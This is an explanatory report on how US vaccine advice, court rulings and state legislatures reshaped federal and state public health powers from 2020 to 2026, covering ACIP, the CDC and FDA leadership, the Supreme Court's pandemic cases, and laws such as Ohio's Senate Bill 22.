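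Kennedy meanwhile prepared to appoint another panel. A notice in April 2026 renewed ACIP for two years and left the choice of members, chair and vice chair to the secretary. Becker's Hospital Review reports that secretaries could already appoint members but had usually filled seats in rotation, from vetted nominations. A new charter followed in June. HHS is taking nominations until 31 December 2026, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter and is one of the plaintiffs, has urged qualified experts to apply.

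### Four heads of the CDC in just over a year

Trump's first choice to run the CDC, the physician and former congressman David Weldon, withdrew in March 2025 for lack of support in the Senate. His second, Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who had been acting director, took office on 31 July 2025 and lost the post on 27 August.

Monarez told a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had demanded she promise to approve every recommendation of his new vaccine panel in advance, whatever the evidence, and to dismiss career scientists without cause. She refused both. Two weeks earlier, Kennedy had told senators that he never demanded advance approval. He said he had asked Monarez whether she was trustworthy and she had answered no.

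Both accounts come from people with a strong interest in the outcome. But three senior agency officials acted as though they believed Monarez, resigning on the day she was dismissed: Debra Houry, the chief medical officer; Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the immunization centre; and Daniel Jernigan, who ran the centre for emerging infections. Daskalakis wrote that the agency had become a tool for producing policies that did not reflect scientific reality, and that no one from his centre had ever briefed Kennedy. Houry testified that she had learned from social media that Kennedy was withdrawing the advice to vaccinate pregnant women and healthy children against COVID-19.

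Their complaint resembles what CDC officials told investigators about 2020, but the scale was larger. In 2020, Trump's appointees worked around career scientists to alter a title or delay an article. In 2025, they could replace the scientists' advisers and decide the recommendation themselves. A secretary is entitled to officials who carry out his policy, as Kennedy's defenders would say, but not to a promise that they will endorse scientific advice before anyone has written it. If Monarez's account is right, Kennedy asked her for that promise.

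After her dismissal, the CDC had two acting directors who also held other jobs. O'Neill served until he left HHS in February 2026. Bhattacharya, a leading critic of the pandemic response, then ran both the NIH and the CDC, the agency most closely associated with that response. Erica Schwartz, a deputy surgeon general in Trump's first term, now leads the CDC. The Senate confirmed her on 5 August 2026, mostly along party lines. Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026) lists outbreaks of measles and cyclosporiasis at home and Ebola in Africa among the problems she faces. The Associated Press's *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as new CDC director* (2026) describes the agency as "beleaguered by political meddling and low morale".

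The CDC also lost staff. In March 2025 Kennedy announced that HHS would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, about half through dismissals and the rest through retirements and buyouts. The plan cut about 2,400 jobs at the CDC and 3,500 at the FDA. HHS said it would save money and remove duplication, but some of the cuts ended work that nobody else was doing. When Milwaukee asked for help with lead poisoning in its schools that spring, the CDC had to refuse because it had dismissed its lead poisoning specialists.

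HHS later rehired several hundred CDC employees. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, it sent dismissal notices to about 1,300 more and withdrew roughly 700 of them almost immediately, blaming an error. Staff of the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* were among those dismissed and recalled. The law that ended the shutdown in November reversed the remaining October dismissals, but it could not bring back people who had already taken other jobs.

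### A narrower change at the FDA

Peter Marks, the FDA's biologics chief and best-known vaccine regulator, resigned under pressure in March 2025, before senior officials left the CDC. He had defended the two-month safety standard in 2020. Marks wrote that Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". HHS replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he would not support restoring science to its "golden standard".

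Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who had attacked the FDA's pandemic decisions, took over Marks's office in May. He and the new commissioner, the surgeon Marty Makary, announced that they would readily approve updated COVID-19 vaccines for people over 65 or at high risk, but wanted randomized trials before approving them for healthy younger people. Reasonable regulators could hold that view, and several European countries had already limited their recommendations similarly. The policy also addressed a complaint from 2021, when two senior FDA officials opposed boosters for everyone.

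Prasad's use of the office is harder to defend. Internal memos show that he overruled his own reviewers to narrow the use of two COVID-19 vaccines. In November 2025 he told staff that the vaccines had killed at least ten children, but did not publish the data. Twelve former commissioners, who served presidents of both parties, objected in *The New England Journal of Medicine* to his plans for stricter vaccine rules. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, but reversed the decision within weeks.

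The FDA's drug centre also had high turnover. Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist with decades at the agency, took over the centre in November 2025 and announced his retirement about three weeks later. His successor was the fifth person to lead it that year. The FDA still kept issuing decisions, because companies' applications come with deadlines and the agency does not need an outside panel's vote to approve a product. The CDC, by contrast, had depended on ACIP for its vaccine advice, so that advice stopped when the panel did.

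### Rival schedules

Since 1995 the CDC, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Academy of Family Physicians had jointly published one schedule of childhood vaccines. A parent would get the same answer from a doctor, a school nurse and a federal website. States differed over which vaccines they required for school and whom they exempted, but nearly all based their requirements on that schedule.

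The American Academy of Pediatrics broke with the CDC on 19 August 2025 by recommending COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months. Obstetricians recommended it for pregnant women a few days later. Kennedy called the academy's list "corporate-friendly" and pointed out that the academy receives donations from vaccine makers. He also warned, as Murphy records, that the law shielding doctors and hospitals from vaccine injury claims did not cover advice that departed from the CDC's list. The warning gave cautious doctors a reason to follow the CDC, whether or not it was legally correct.

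ACIP's trouble created a legal problem for state governments as well as a medical one, because many state laws let pharmacists give only vaccines that ACIP recommended, or used its list to decide what insurers must cover. When the CDC's advice on COVID-19 vaccines became uncertain in late August 2025, the pharmacy chain CVS began asking for prescriptions in more than a dozen states and at first did not offer the new vaccines in three others.

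California, Oregon and Washington announced a West Coast Health Alliance on 3 September 2025, and Hawaii joined soon after. Two weeks later the alliance published its own winter vaccine advice, drawing on the medical societies' recommendations. California also passed a law that tied insurance coverage to ACIP's list as it stood on 1 January 2025 and let the state's health department update that list. A group of northeastern states and New York City made similar arrangements. In October, fifteen Democratic governors formed a wider alliance to share data and coordinate advice.

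Insurers moved in the same direction. In September 2025, AHIP, their main trade association, promised that its members would cover every vaccine ACIP had recommended as of 1 September, at no cost to patients, until the end of 2026. Insurers have a financial reason to cover vaccines, since treating a child in hospital for measles costs far more than the two vaccine doses.

These measures kept vaccines available but left the public with conflicting advice. In January 2026, a mother in Seattle who had tested negative for hepatitis B could read on the CDC's website that vaccinating her newborn was an individual decision, while her paediatrician and her state recommended a dose within a day of birth. Murphy's order in March brought the federal schedule closer to the paediatricians' again, but by then many doctors had stopped treating the CDC as the authority. Daskalakis, now at a health centre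 in Brooklyn, advises doctors to check other sources before believing what they see on the CDC's website, according to IDSA Reporter.

The new arrangements also followed party lines. Democratic governors led the alliances. In Florida, under a Republican governor, the state's surgeon general announced in September 2025 that he wanted to end all vaccine requirements for schoolchildren. HHS responded to the West Coast alliance by accusing Democratic-run states of destroying trust themselves, with school closures, masks for toddlers and vaccine passports. The official advice a family received then depended partly on how its state voted, as school reopening had in 2020.

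Having several advisers has some advantages. The CDC's six-foot rule lasted as long as it did partly because so many schools deferred to one agency, and a rival with a good argument might have ended it sooner. Rivals can also let others check their work, as the Vaccine Integrity Project, set up by a University of Minnesota research centre in 2025, does by publishing how it searches for studies. But a parent can't easily tell a careful review from a careless one, and may choose the adviser whose politics seem familiar.

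Professional societies have been trying to do ACIP's job for more than a year, according to The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026). Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told a conference in autumn 2026 that the societies lacked the resources to replace a working panel and called their guidance "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". Rochelle Walensky, the former CDC director, listed questions that still lack federal advice, such as whether babies should get an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. A medical society can answer that question for doctors, but it can't add a vaccine to the Vaccines for Children programme, because that has required an ACIP vote since 1993.

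## How courts narrowed emergency health powers

In 1905 the US Supreme Court let Cambridge, Massachusetts, fine a pastor, Henning Jacobson, five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccination. *Federalism’s Fallacy at the Forefront of Public Health Law* calls it probably the most famous case in American public health law, and judges long treated it as a reason to defer to health officials in an epidemic. Most judges still deferred in 2020. Individuals, businesses and religious groups brought more than 1,000 suits against pandemic orders, according to Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), which summarizes a study by the law scholar Michelle Mello and colleagues. By March 2023 the challengers had won at least one claim in only 112 of those suits, but some of the wins came in the highest courts, which set the rules for later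 emergencies.

### Stay-at-home orders in Wisconsin and Michigan

On 16 April 2020 Andrea Palm, who ran Wisconsin's health department, ordered everyone in the state to stay at home until 26 May. Her order also closed businesses she considered non-essential and banned most travel, with up to 30 days in jail for violators. She relied on a state law that let her department take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases". The legislature sued, and on 13 May the state's highest court voted 4 to 3 to strike down nearly all of it.

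In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Secretary-Designee Andrea Palm* (2020), the majority held that Palm's order was a "rule" because it bound everyone in the state. She should therefore have used the procedure for emergency rules, which expire after 150 days unless a legislative committee extends them. The majority also found that the power to quarantine people suspected of infection did not extend to confining the whole population. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack accepted that a governor must act at once when a forest fire breaks out, but reasoned that a pandemic lasts for months, which leaves time to involve the legislature.

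Brian Hagedorn, a conservative justice, dissented. He wrote that the legislature might have "buyer's remorse" about the power it had given the department, but that judges had to apply the law as it stood, according to WisPolitics' *State Supreme Court strikes down Evers stay at home order*.

Schools stayed closed because the court left that part of the order in place. The department could still make an emergency rule, and local health officers kept their own powers. Governor Tony Evers's emergency powers lasted 60 days, and he declared new COVID-19 emergencies in July and September. In *Jere Fabick v. Tony Evers* (2021), the same court held those declarations unlawful too.

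Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, could use two emergency laws. Under a 1976 act, an emergency ended after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. A 1945 act had no time limit and allowed reasonable orders that were necessary "to protect life and property". The legislature extended the emergency only to 30 April 2020. That day Whitmer ended it under the 1976 act and immediately declared it again, citing both laws. Clinics that had been forced to postpone treatment and a patient waiting for a knee replacement sued.

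The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on 2 October 2020 in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court*. All seven justices agreed that Whitmer could not restart the time limit on her emergency powers under the 1976 act. The court also struck down the 1945 act, by 4 votes to 3, because it gave the governor lawmaking power over almost any subject for an unlimited time, with only the words "reasonable" and "necessary" as limits. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack argued in dissent that those limits were as precise as the subject allowed.

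The ruling changed little at first because, within days, Michigan's health director issued nearly identical orders under a third law, on epidemics. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, called this an attempt to sidestep the court. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) later found the epidemic law unconstitutional as well. In November 2024 the state's Supreme Court held that the dispute was moot and vacated that finding, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *T&V Associates, Inc. v. Director of Health and Human Services*.

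### Worship in New York

In October 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones, where the virus was spreading fastest, and to 25 in "orange" zones. The Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organization, sued, arguing that these limits violated the First Amendment's protection of religious practice. They did not dispute that state law let Cuomo issue such orders.

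In May, the US Supreme Court refused, by 5 votes to 4, to block California's limits on worship. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that elected officials should make such decisions while so little was known about the virus. By November, Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and the court blocked New York's limits by 5 votes to 4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo*.

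The US Supreme Court compared the limits on worship with those on businesses. A large shop in Brooklyn could have hundreds of customers in a day and an acupuncturist could admit any number of people, but a church with 1,000 seats could admit only ten. Because New York treated worship worse, its limits had to pass "strict scrutiny", which meant the state had to show that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The majority thought that a limit based on the size of the building would have been enough. It also noted that the churches and synagogues had operated for months without an outbreak. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the Jacobson case had never justified weaker protection of rights in an epidemic.

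Cuomo had already moved the affected areas to a "yellow" zone, where services could fill half the building, so the dissenters saw no need for the Court to step in. New York could still restrict worship if it restricted comparable activities as strictly. In February 2021 the justices blocked California's ban on indoor worship but let the state keep a limit of 25% of capacity, so Mello goes a little too far in finding it hard to imagine that any health order limiting religious practice could now survive. Two months later, though, the justices blocked California's limits on prayer meetings in homes.

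### The CDC's ban on evictions

In March 2020, Congress suspended evictions from federally supported housing for 120 days. After that protection ran out, the CDC under Trump imposed its own ban in September. It covered rental homes across the country, with penalties of up to a year in jail and a $250,000 fine. The Biden administration later extended it.

The CDC based its eviction moratorium on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which authorizes regulations that officials judge necessary to stop disease spreading between states. The agency reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to another state and that some of those would be infected. The section lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, followed by "other measures". Officials had rarely used it for anything broader than a 1975 ban on selling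 small turtles, which carry salmonella.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the CDC's eviction ban in place by a single vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, agreed with the landlords that the CDC lacked the power to impose the ban, but saw no point in ending it when it had only weeks to run. It expired on 31 July. Three days later, after House Democrats demanded action, the CDC issued a new ban for counties with high transmission. Biden admitted to reporters that most constitutional scholars expected it to fail in court.

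The Supreme Court ended the CDC's eviction ban by 6 votes to 3 on 26 August 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority read the law's list of permitted measures, which included fumigation, as a guide to what else the CDC could order. It reasoned that fumigation destroys the source of disease directly, whereas an eviction ban affects the spread of disease only through a chain of possible events. It also said that Congress must "speak clearly" when it gives an agency power of "vast economic and political significance". The ban protected at least six million tenants at risk of eviction, and the government's reading of the law would apparently have also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries or internet service for people at home.

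Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that Congress had added the list to confirm certain powers, not to limit the rest. The section clearly allows quarantine, which restricts people far more than a pause in evictions. Congress had extended the CDC's ban by a month in December 2020, so it can hardly have thought the agency was acting unlawfully. But that vote shows that Congress could authorize a ban when it wanted one, and it did not do so again. The ruling left Congress free to authorize another ban, and the CDC kept its power to quarantine infected travellers.

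### Vaccine rules for workers

In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, published a rule that workers at employers with at least 100 staff must be vaccinated, or wear a mask and take a weekly test. The rule covered 84 million people. OSHA relied on a 1970 law that lets it issue emergency standards, without the usual public comment, when workers face "grave danger" from toxic substances or "new hazards". It had used that power only nine times before.

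On 13 January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the US Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested weekly. The majority repeated that Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency powers of vast economic and political significance. It found that the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covered the dangers of work, not dangers that people also face at home, school and sporting events. It also objected that the rule treated lifeguards the same as meatpackers. OSHA could still regulate crowded workplaces or laboratories that handled the virus, and states kept their own powers. OSHA withdrew the rule two weeks later.

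The government had estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, while employers predicted it would cost billions of dollars. The majority wrote that it was not the judges' role to weigh these against each other, but the three dissenters thought the judges were doing exactly that. They argued that OSHA knew about workplaces and answered to an elected president, whereas a court was "insulated from responsibility for any damage it causes" (quoted in SCOTUSblog).

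On the same day, the justices allowed a stricter rule, which required vaccination at health facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people. The votes were 6 to 3 against OSHA and 5 to 4 for the health department, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Nixes OSHA Vaccine-Or-Test Mandate But Okays Healthcare Worker Vaccine Mandate* (2022). Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the majority pointed out that Congress had let the health secretary set conditions on this funding to protect patients' "health and safety", which clearly covered a rule to stop staff infecting patients.

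### Masks on planes and trains

Shortly after Biden took office, the CDC again used section 361, this time to issue the mask order for public transport that it had wanted in 2020. The health journalist Julie Appleby describes the order as one of the CDC's few pandemic rules.

On 18 April 2022, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, struck down the CDC's mask requirement for travelers. The government had argued that masks counted as "sanitation", one of the measures listed in the Public Health Service Act. Mizelle decided that in 1944, when the act was passed, the word meant cleaning something, and that masks don't clean anything. She also faulted the CDC for skipping public comment and for explaining its choices poorly. Airlines dropped the requirement within hours. Eleven days later, after enforcement had stopped, another judge in the same district upheld the same order.

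The government appealed, but the national health emergency ended in May 2023, before the appeals court ruled. In June, the court declared the case moot and vacated Mizelle's decision, so it is not binding. No higher court has decided whether the CDC can require masks on planes.

The mask order had a much stronger basis in section 361 than the eviction ban did. It applied to people travelling between states, the section's main subject, and masks act directly on the spread of the virus. Judges might have been more willing to accept the order if the CDC had not already stretched the section to cover landlords.

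### The major questions doctrine and Loper Bright

Legislators had written most of these laws in broad terms decades earlier, because they could not know what the next emergency would require. In 2020 and 2021 officials used them in ways nobody had before, and judges took the novelty as a sign that legislators had never meant to allow those uses. Clearer wording would have helped the CDC and OSHA, but not Cuomo, who lost over constitutional rights. Whitmer would have needed a narrower law, not a clearer one, because the court accepted that the 1945 act covered epidemics.

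The requirement that Congress speak clearly became known as the major questions doctrine, which applies to decisions of vast economic or political importance. Judges normally look for the best reading of a statute, but under the doctrine an agency with a plausible reading still loses if Congress did not clearly grant the power. The idea goes back at least to 2000, when the Supreme Court refused to let the FDA regulate tobacco, but the justices used it only occasionally before the pandemic. Gorsuch referred to the doctrine by name in the OSHA case and said its purpose was to keep lawmaking with elected representatives.

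Five months after the OSHA ruling, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a majority used the name "major questions doctrine" for the first time and cited the eviction and OSHA rulings as precedents. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency lost because the Clean Air Act did not expressly give it the power to move electricity generation away from coal. Justice Elena Kagan objected that her colleagues claimed to follow the text of statutes but abandoned it when it favoured regulators. In 2023 the same six justices cited the pandemic rulings again when they stopped Biden from cancelling about $430 billion in student debt under a law on national emergencies, which he had invoked because of COVID-19.

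*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned more ordinary disputes. Since 1984, under *Chevron* deference, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. *The Supreme Court just limited federal power* (Armour, 2024) reported that the ruling was expected to have dramatic consequences for health care, which depends on thousands of federal rules.

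The effect of *Loper Bright* on emergency orders is probably smaller. The Supreme Court did not rely on *Chevron* in any of the pandemic cases, and judges must still respect discretion that Congress has plainly given an agency. An agency can also still win if its reading of the law is the best one. The major questions doctrine is the greater obstacle in a crisis, when an agency is most likely to attempt something large and new.

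### Emergency powers in 2025 and 2026

The most important recent ruling on emergency powers was about tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, and claimed that a 1977 law on economic emergencies let him tax imports. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that claim 6–3 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, writing that there was "no exception" to it "for emergency statutes". Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so it does not bind other courts. The three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* quotes an opinion dismissing the doctrine as an unneeded "thumb on the interpretive scales".

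The six justices who blocked the eviction ban and the OSHA rule were all Republican appointees, and the three dissenters were all Democratic appointees, so critics could easily suspect that the major questions doctrine was a way to block regulation by Democrats. The tariff ruling weakens that suspicion, because three of the six applied the doctrine to a Republican president's central economic policy, though the other three dissented.

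The Supreme Court decided no case about a pandemic order in its 2025–26 term, but it reopened a dispute over school vaccination. In *Miller v. McDonald*, an appeals court had let New York refuse religious exemptions, and the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of a 2025 decision on parents' religious rights. The justices did not require a different result, but James Hodge, a public health law professor writing in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Supreme Court Signals Reticence to Protect Public Health* (2026), thinks the appeals court can realistically only grant the exemptions. If he is right, reasoning that judges developed in 2020 for limits on church attendance will affect measles outbreaks in schools.

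### Overreach or lost capacity

People who welcome the rulings see them as a check on officials who kept using emergency powers after legislators had time to act. Good evidence supports this view. Whitmer ended an emergency and declared it again the same day because the legislature would not extend it. The CDC reissued its eviction ban after a majority of the justices had indicated that it was unlawful. Whether landlords or taxpayers should bear the cost of keeping tenants housed is also a value judgment rather than an epidemiological question.

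Mello and her co-authors find many of the rulings troubling, but they think it reasonable for judges to demand evidence, especially as an emergency goes on. Officials should be able to explain why a church service is riskier than a shop, or why younger pupils can sit three feet apart when older ones need six. Mello expects such explanations to help officials win in court and to build trust.

Critics of the rulings argue that they took away powers the country will need in an emergency unlike the last one. Legislators add phrases such as "other measures" because they can't foresee what a new disease will require. Mello argues that judges who treat those phrases as meaningless expect Congress to have predicted the exact situation. The Supreme Court also decided most of its pandemic cases on an emergency timetable, often without a hearing and with little explanation, which makes it harder for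 officials to tell what remains lawful.

In Missouri, a ruling on COVID-19 orders also affected the response to another disease. In November 2021, a county judge held that local COVID-19 health orders violated the state constitution. The attorney general did not appeal, and told health departments to stop enforcing such orders immediately. *Engaging Community-Based Organizations to Address Barriers in Public Health Programs* reports that St. Clair County then halted its investigation of an outbreak of respiratory syncytial virus, which can be dangerous for babies, among children at a nursery.

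The case for judicial restraint is strongest in the first weeks of an epidemic, when waiting for a legislature could lead to many deaths. Wisconsin's judges acted within two months, but the U.S. Supreme Court first blocked a pandemic restriction in November 2020 and first ruled against a federal health agency in August 2021. By then Congress had passed several large pandemic laws and could have authorized an eviction ban or a workplace mandate if a majority had wanted one. Congress has still not rewritten section 361, so in another pandemic the CDC would have to rely on the same 1944 wording, which the Supreme Court is now much less willing to read broadly.

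## How state legislatures rewrote health officials' powers

Congress did not change the CDC's quarantine powers, but state legislators began rewriting health officials' emergency powers during the pandemic. Between January 2021 and May 2022, they introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority and passed 191, according to Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research (2023). Of the new laws, 163 regulated particular measures such as masks and vaccination, 65 limited emergency authority, and 17 strengthened it, with many laws falling into more than one group.

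### What the laws limited

Many legislatures put time limits on emergency orders. Under a 2021 Kentucky law, orders that restrict schools, businesses or worship, or that quarantine people, expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections*. Florida limited local emergency orders to seven days, which a local council could extend to a total of no more than 42 days.

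Other laws let elected politicians block or cancel individual orders. Utah's legislature can cancel an order from the state health department, and county councils can cancel one from a local department. In Indiana, a local emergency order stricter than the governor's needs approval from the county or city council. West Virginia lets a local health board's emergency rule take effect immediately, but the county or city that appoints the board must approve or reject it within 30 days.

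Some legislatures banned particular measures. North Dakota's legislature barred the state health officer and statewide elected officials from requiring anyone to wear a mask. Montana's stopped local health boards from quarantining people who had been exposed to a disease but were not yet ill. It also barred most employers from requiring vaccines, including those for flu, as KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* reported in September 2021.

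Legislators also used preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Iowa stopped cities and counties from making property owners adopt stricter mask rules than the state's. In Montana, local governments whose health rules go further than the state's can lose 20% of some grants. Temple's researchers found 30 preemption laws in 12 states. Kansas was the only state to let counties adopt looser rules than the governor's.

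### Ohio's Senate Bill 22, clause by clause

Ohio's act of March 2021 combined most of these limits. According to *S.B. 22 Final Analysis* (Bethel and Hoskins, 2021), written for the legislature's research service, legislators can cancel any order issued under a state of emergency from the day the governor declares it. After 30 days, they can end the emergency itself. It expires after 90 days unless they extend it, which they can do by 60 days at a time, as often as they like.

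Once an emergency has ended, the governor can't declare a similar one for 60 days without the legislature's permission. The same limit applies to reissuing a cancelled order. This prevents same-day renewals like Governor Whitmer's in Michigan. The legislature acts by concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass and the governor cannot veto.

Several clauses apply even when there is no emergency. Legislators can cancel the state health department's orders against infectious disease at any time. Local health boards lost their general power to close schools and ban gatherings. They can quarantine only people medically diagnosed with the disease or people who have had direct contact with someone diagnosed. Their other disease-control orders can cover only those same people, or businesses with a documented case in the building, and any order covering a whole class of people is void.

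The act also created an oversight committee of six legislators, four from the majority party and two from the minority. The committee advises the governor and the health department, and its chair can issue subpoenas with the approval of the committee and the leaders of both chambers. Anyone can challenge an emergency order in court in their home county, and the state pays their legal costs if they win.

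On 23 March 2021, Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, vetoed a bill that let lawmakers veto health orders, and the legislature overrode him the next day. He had called an earlier version a "grave mistake", according to the Ohio House's *Bill giving Ohio lawmakers veto power over health orders heads to governor*.

### Why the counts differ

By September 2021, KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, had found that at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers. Eight months later, *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) reported Temple University's count of only 21. Temple's count had risen from 19 in November 2021, as reported in an earlier edition of the brief (Moran-McCabe, 2021), so repeals do not explain why it was lower than KFF's.

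The difference comes from which laws each counted. The journalists included any law since the start of the pandemic that weakened the government's authority to protect public health. These included laws in at least 17 states against COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports, or making it easier to avoid vaccine requirements. Temple counted only laws that took effect after 1 January 2021 and limited emergency orders by a governor or state health official. Iowa's ban on mask rules in schools and West Virginia's law on local boards don't fit that definition, and neither state is on Temple's list. When Temple's researchers also counted limits on local officials, they found 25 states for the same period, close to the journalists' figure.

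By March 2023 the total had reached at least 30 states, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that combined both collections with one from the association of state health officials. Marginal Revolution's *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023) quotes the figure. These are all counts of states, so a state that set a modest time limit on emergencies counts the same as one that banned quarantine. The figure of 26 is the better guide to how widely legislators reacted against pandemic measures, and 21 is the better guide to how many states curbed their own governors and health departments.

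### Model bills and party votes

Kansas legislators acted before any national model bill existed. In June 2020 they made elected county commissioners the local board of health and required local health officers to get the board's approval for orders, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021).

The next month the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hosted an online forum on how legislatures could curb governors' shutdown powers. According to the Washington Post's *Covid backlash hobbles public health and future pandemic response*, the speakers included staff of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a corporate-backed conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators. In the autumn the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, circulated a draft *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020).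 ALEC published almost the same text on its website in January 2021.

ALEC's *Emergency Power Limitation Act* would require every binding emergency order to be "narrowly tailored to serve a compelling public health or safety purpose". The US Supreme Court had applied a similar test to New York's limits on worship, but the model act would extend it to orders of all kinds. Statewide orders that restrict constitutional rights would expire after seven days unless the legislature was in session or the governor called it into session. Even then, they would expire after 30 days unless legislators ratified them. The governor could not simply reissue an expired order.

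Stateline (2021) reported that researchers at two public health associations had found language from ALEC's model in bills in more than a dozen states. John Wiemann, a Missouri legislator, told the *Post* he had used it for a 2021 law on local health orders. The Network for Public Health Law goes further and describes many of the bills as the result of a national campaign that ALEC coordinated. ALEC clearly influenced the laws on emergency powers, but most of the laws that states passed were about masks, vaccines or quarantine, which its model doesn't cover. Ohio's 90-day limit and its clauses on local boards aren't in the model either. Drafting laws is also normal for interest groups. Act for Public Health, a partnership that includes Temple's researchers and the Network, is developing its own legal framework for health officials' powers.

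Republicans controlled nearly all the legislatures that passed limits, according to the *Post*'s analysis. The governors who resisted came from both parties. In Indiana, North Dakota and Ohio, Republican legislators overrode Republican governors. Doug Burgum of North Dakota wrote in his veto message that it would be "irresponsible" to deny his successors a low-cost tool that might save lives. Ohio's Senate overrode DeWine by 23 votes to 10. Republicans held 25 of the 33 seats, so at least two of them voted against the override.

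Temple's list also includes New York and New Jersey, where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. Legislators of either party may resent a governor who rules by decree for a year. *Tracking emergency power reform efforts across the nation*, from the free-market Maine Policy Institute, lists pending bills in at least 31 states, including California, Connecticut and Hawaii. Pending bills are weak evidence, though, because a minority party can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing.

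### Use, extension and second thoughts

Elected officials soon used their new powers. On 12 August 2021 the Salt Lake County Council in Utah overturned a mask order for younger schoolchildren that the county's top health official had issued earlier that week. In Indiana, commissioners in one county overrode a mask mandate. David Welsh, the health officer in Indiana's Ripley County, told KFF Health News that people stopped reporting violations to him as soon as the state's law passed, because they knew the commissioners could overrule him.

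Arkansas Governor Asa Hutchinson, a Republican, signed a ban on mask mandates in April 2021 and soon regretted it. In August, with hospital admissions rising, he called legislators back to make an exception for schools, but they refused. A judge had blocked the law by September.

Legislatures kept passing new limits after the emergency faded, but more slowly. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers, 2024) counted 42 more laws on emergency health powers between May 2022 and October 2023. Twelve limited officials' authority and four strengthened it. In the first months of 2023, legislators introduced 196 bills on school vaccination and on who may give vaccines. Only 11 passed, and eight of those let more kinds of health worker vaccinate. Indiana's legislature, which had curbed local health officers in 2021, increased public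 health funding in 2023 on the advice of a commission the governor had set up.

Kansas went further in 2025. Its legislature overrode a veto by the Democratic governor, Laura Kelly, by 31 votes to 9 in the Senate and 86 to 38 in the House (Kansas Legislature, *Sub Bill for SB29*, 2025). Local health officers, who could previously ban public gatherings during an outbreak, can now only recommend against them. KCUR's *Kansas Legislature ends power of county health officials to ban public gatherings* (2025) reports that the law also exposes officials to lawsuits over quarantine decisions. Kelly objected in her veto message that the bill took away the power to issue quarantines (Kansas Secretary of State, *Substitute for Senate Bill No. 29*, 2025). The official summary by the Kansas Legislative Research Department (2025) describes a narrower change, under which health officers can no longer order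 sheriffs to enforce quarantine and isolation. If nobody enforces them, quarantine orders may in practice amount to advice.

The limits have largely lasted. In June 2026, NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* reported that more than half the states had changed their emergency health powers, many by weakening them. At least 15 laws in 11 states had put new restrictions on declaring a health emergency.

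### Have the limits made outbreaks worse?

There is very little evidence about how the laws have affected later outbreaks. Moran-McCabe and Baumle looked for evaluations in 2022 and found none. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (Adler, Parmet and colleagues, 2024) cites research linking worse COVID-19 outcomes to the political environments that favour such limits. That research can't isolate the laws' effect, because people in the same states were also less likely to be vaccinated.

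The *Post* describes a case from Columbus, Ohio, where a child with measles went around a shopping mall in November 2022 before showing symptoms. It blames Senate Bill 22 for taking away the city's power to quarantine people suspected of infection. The act still allows quarantine after direct contact with a diagnosed person, so the *Post* overstates the change when it claims that Ohio officials can no longer quarantine people exposed to a disease. But the measles virus can stay in the air of a room for up to two hours, so a child can catch it without meeting the person who brought it in, and the act's "direct contact" wording may not cover that child.

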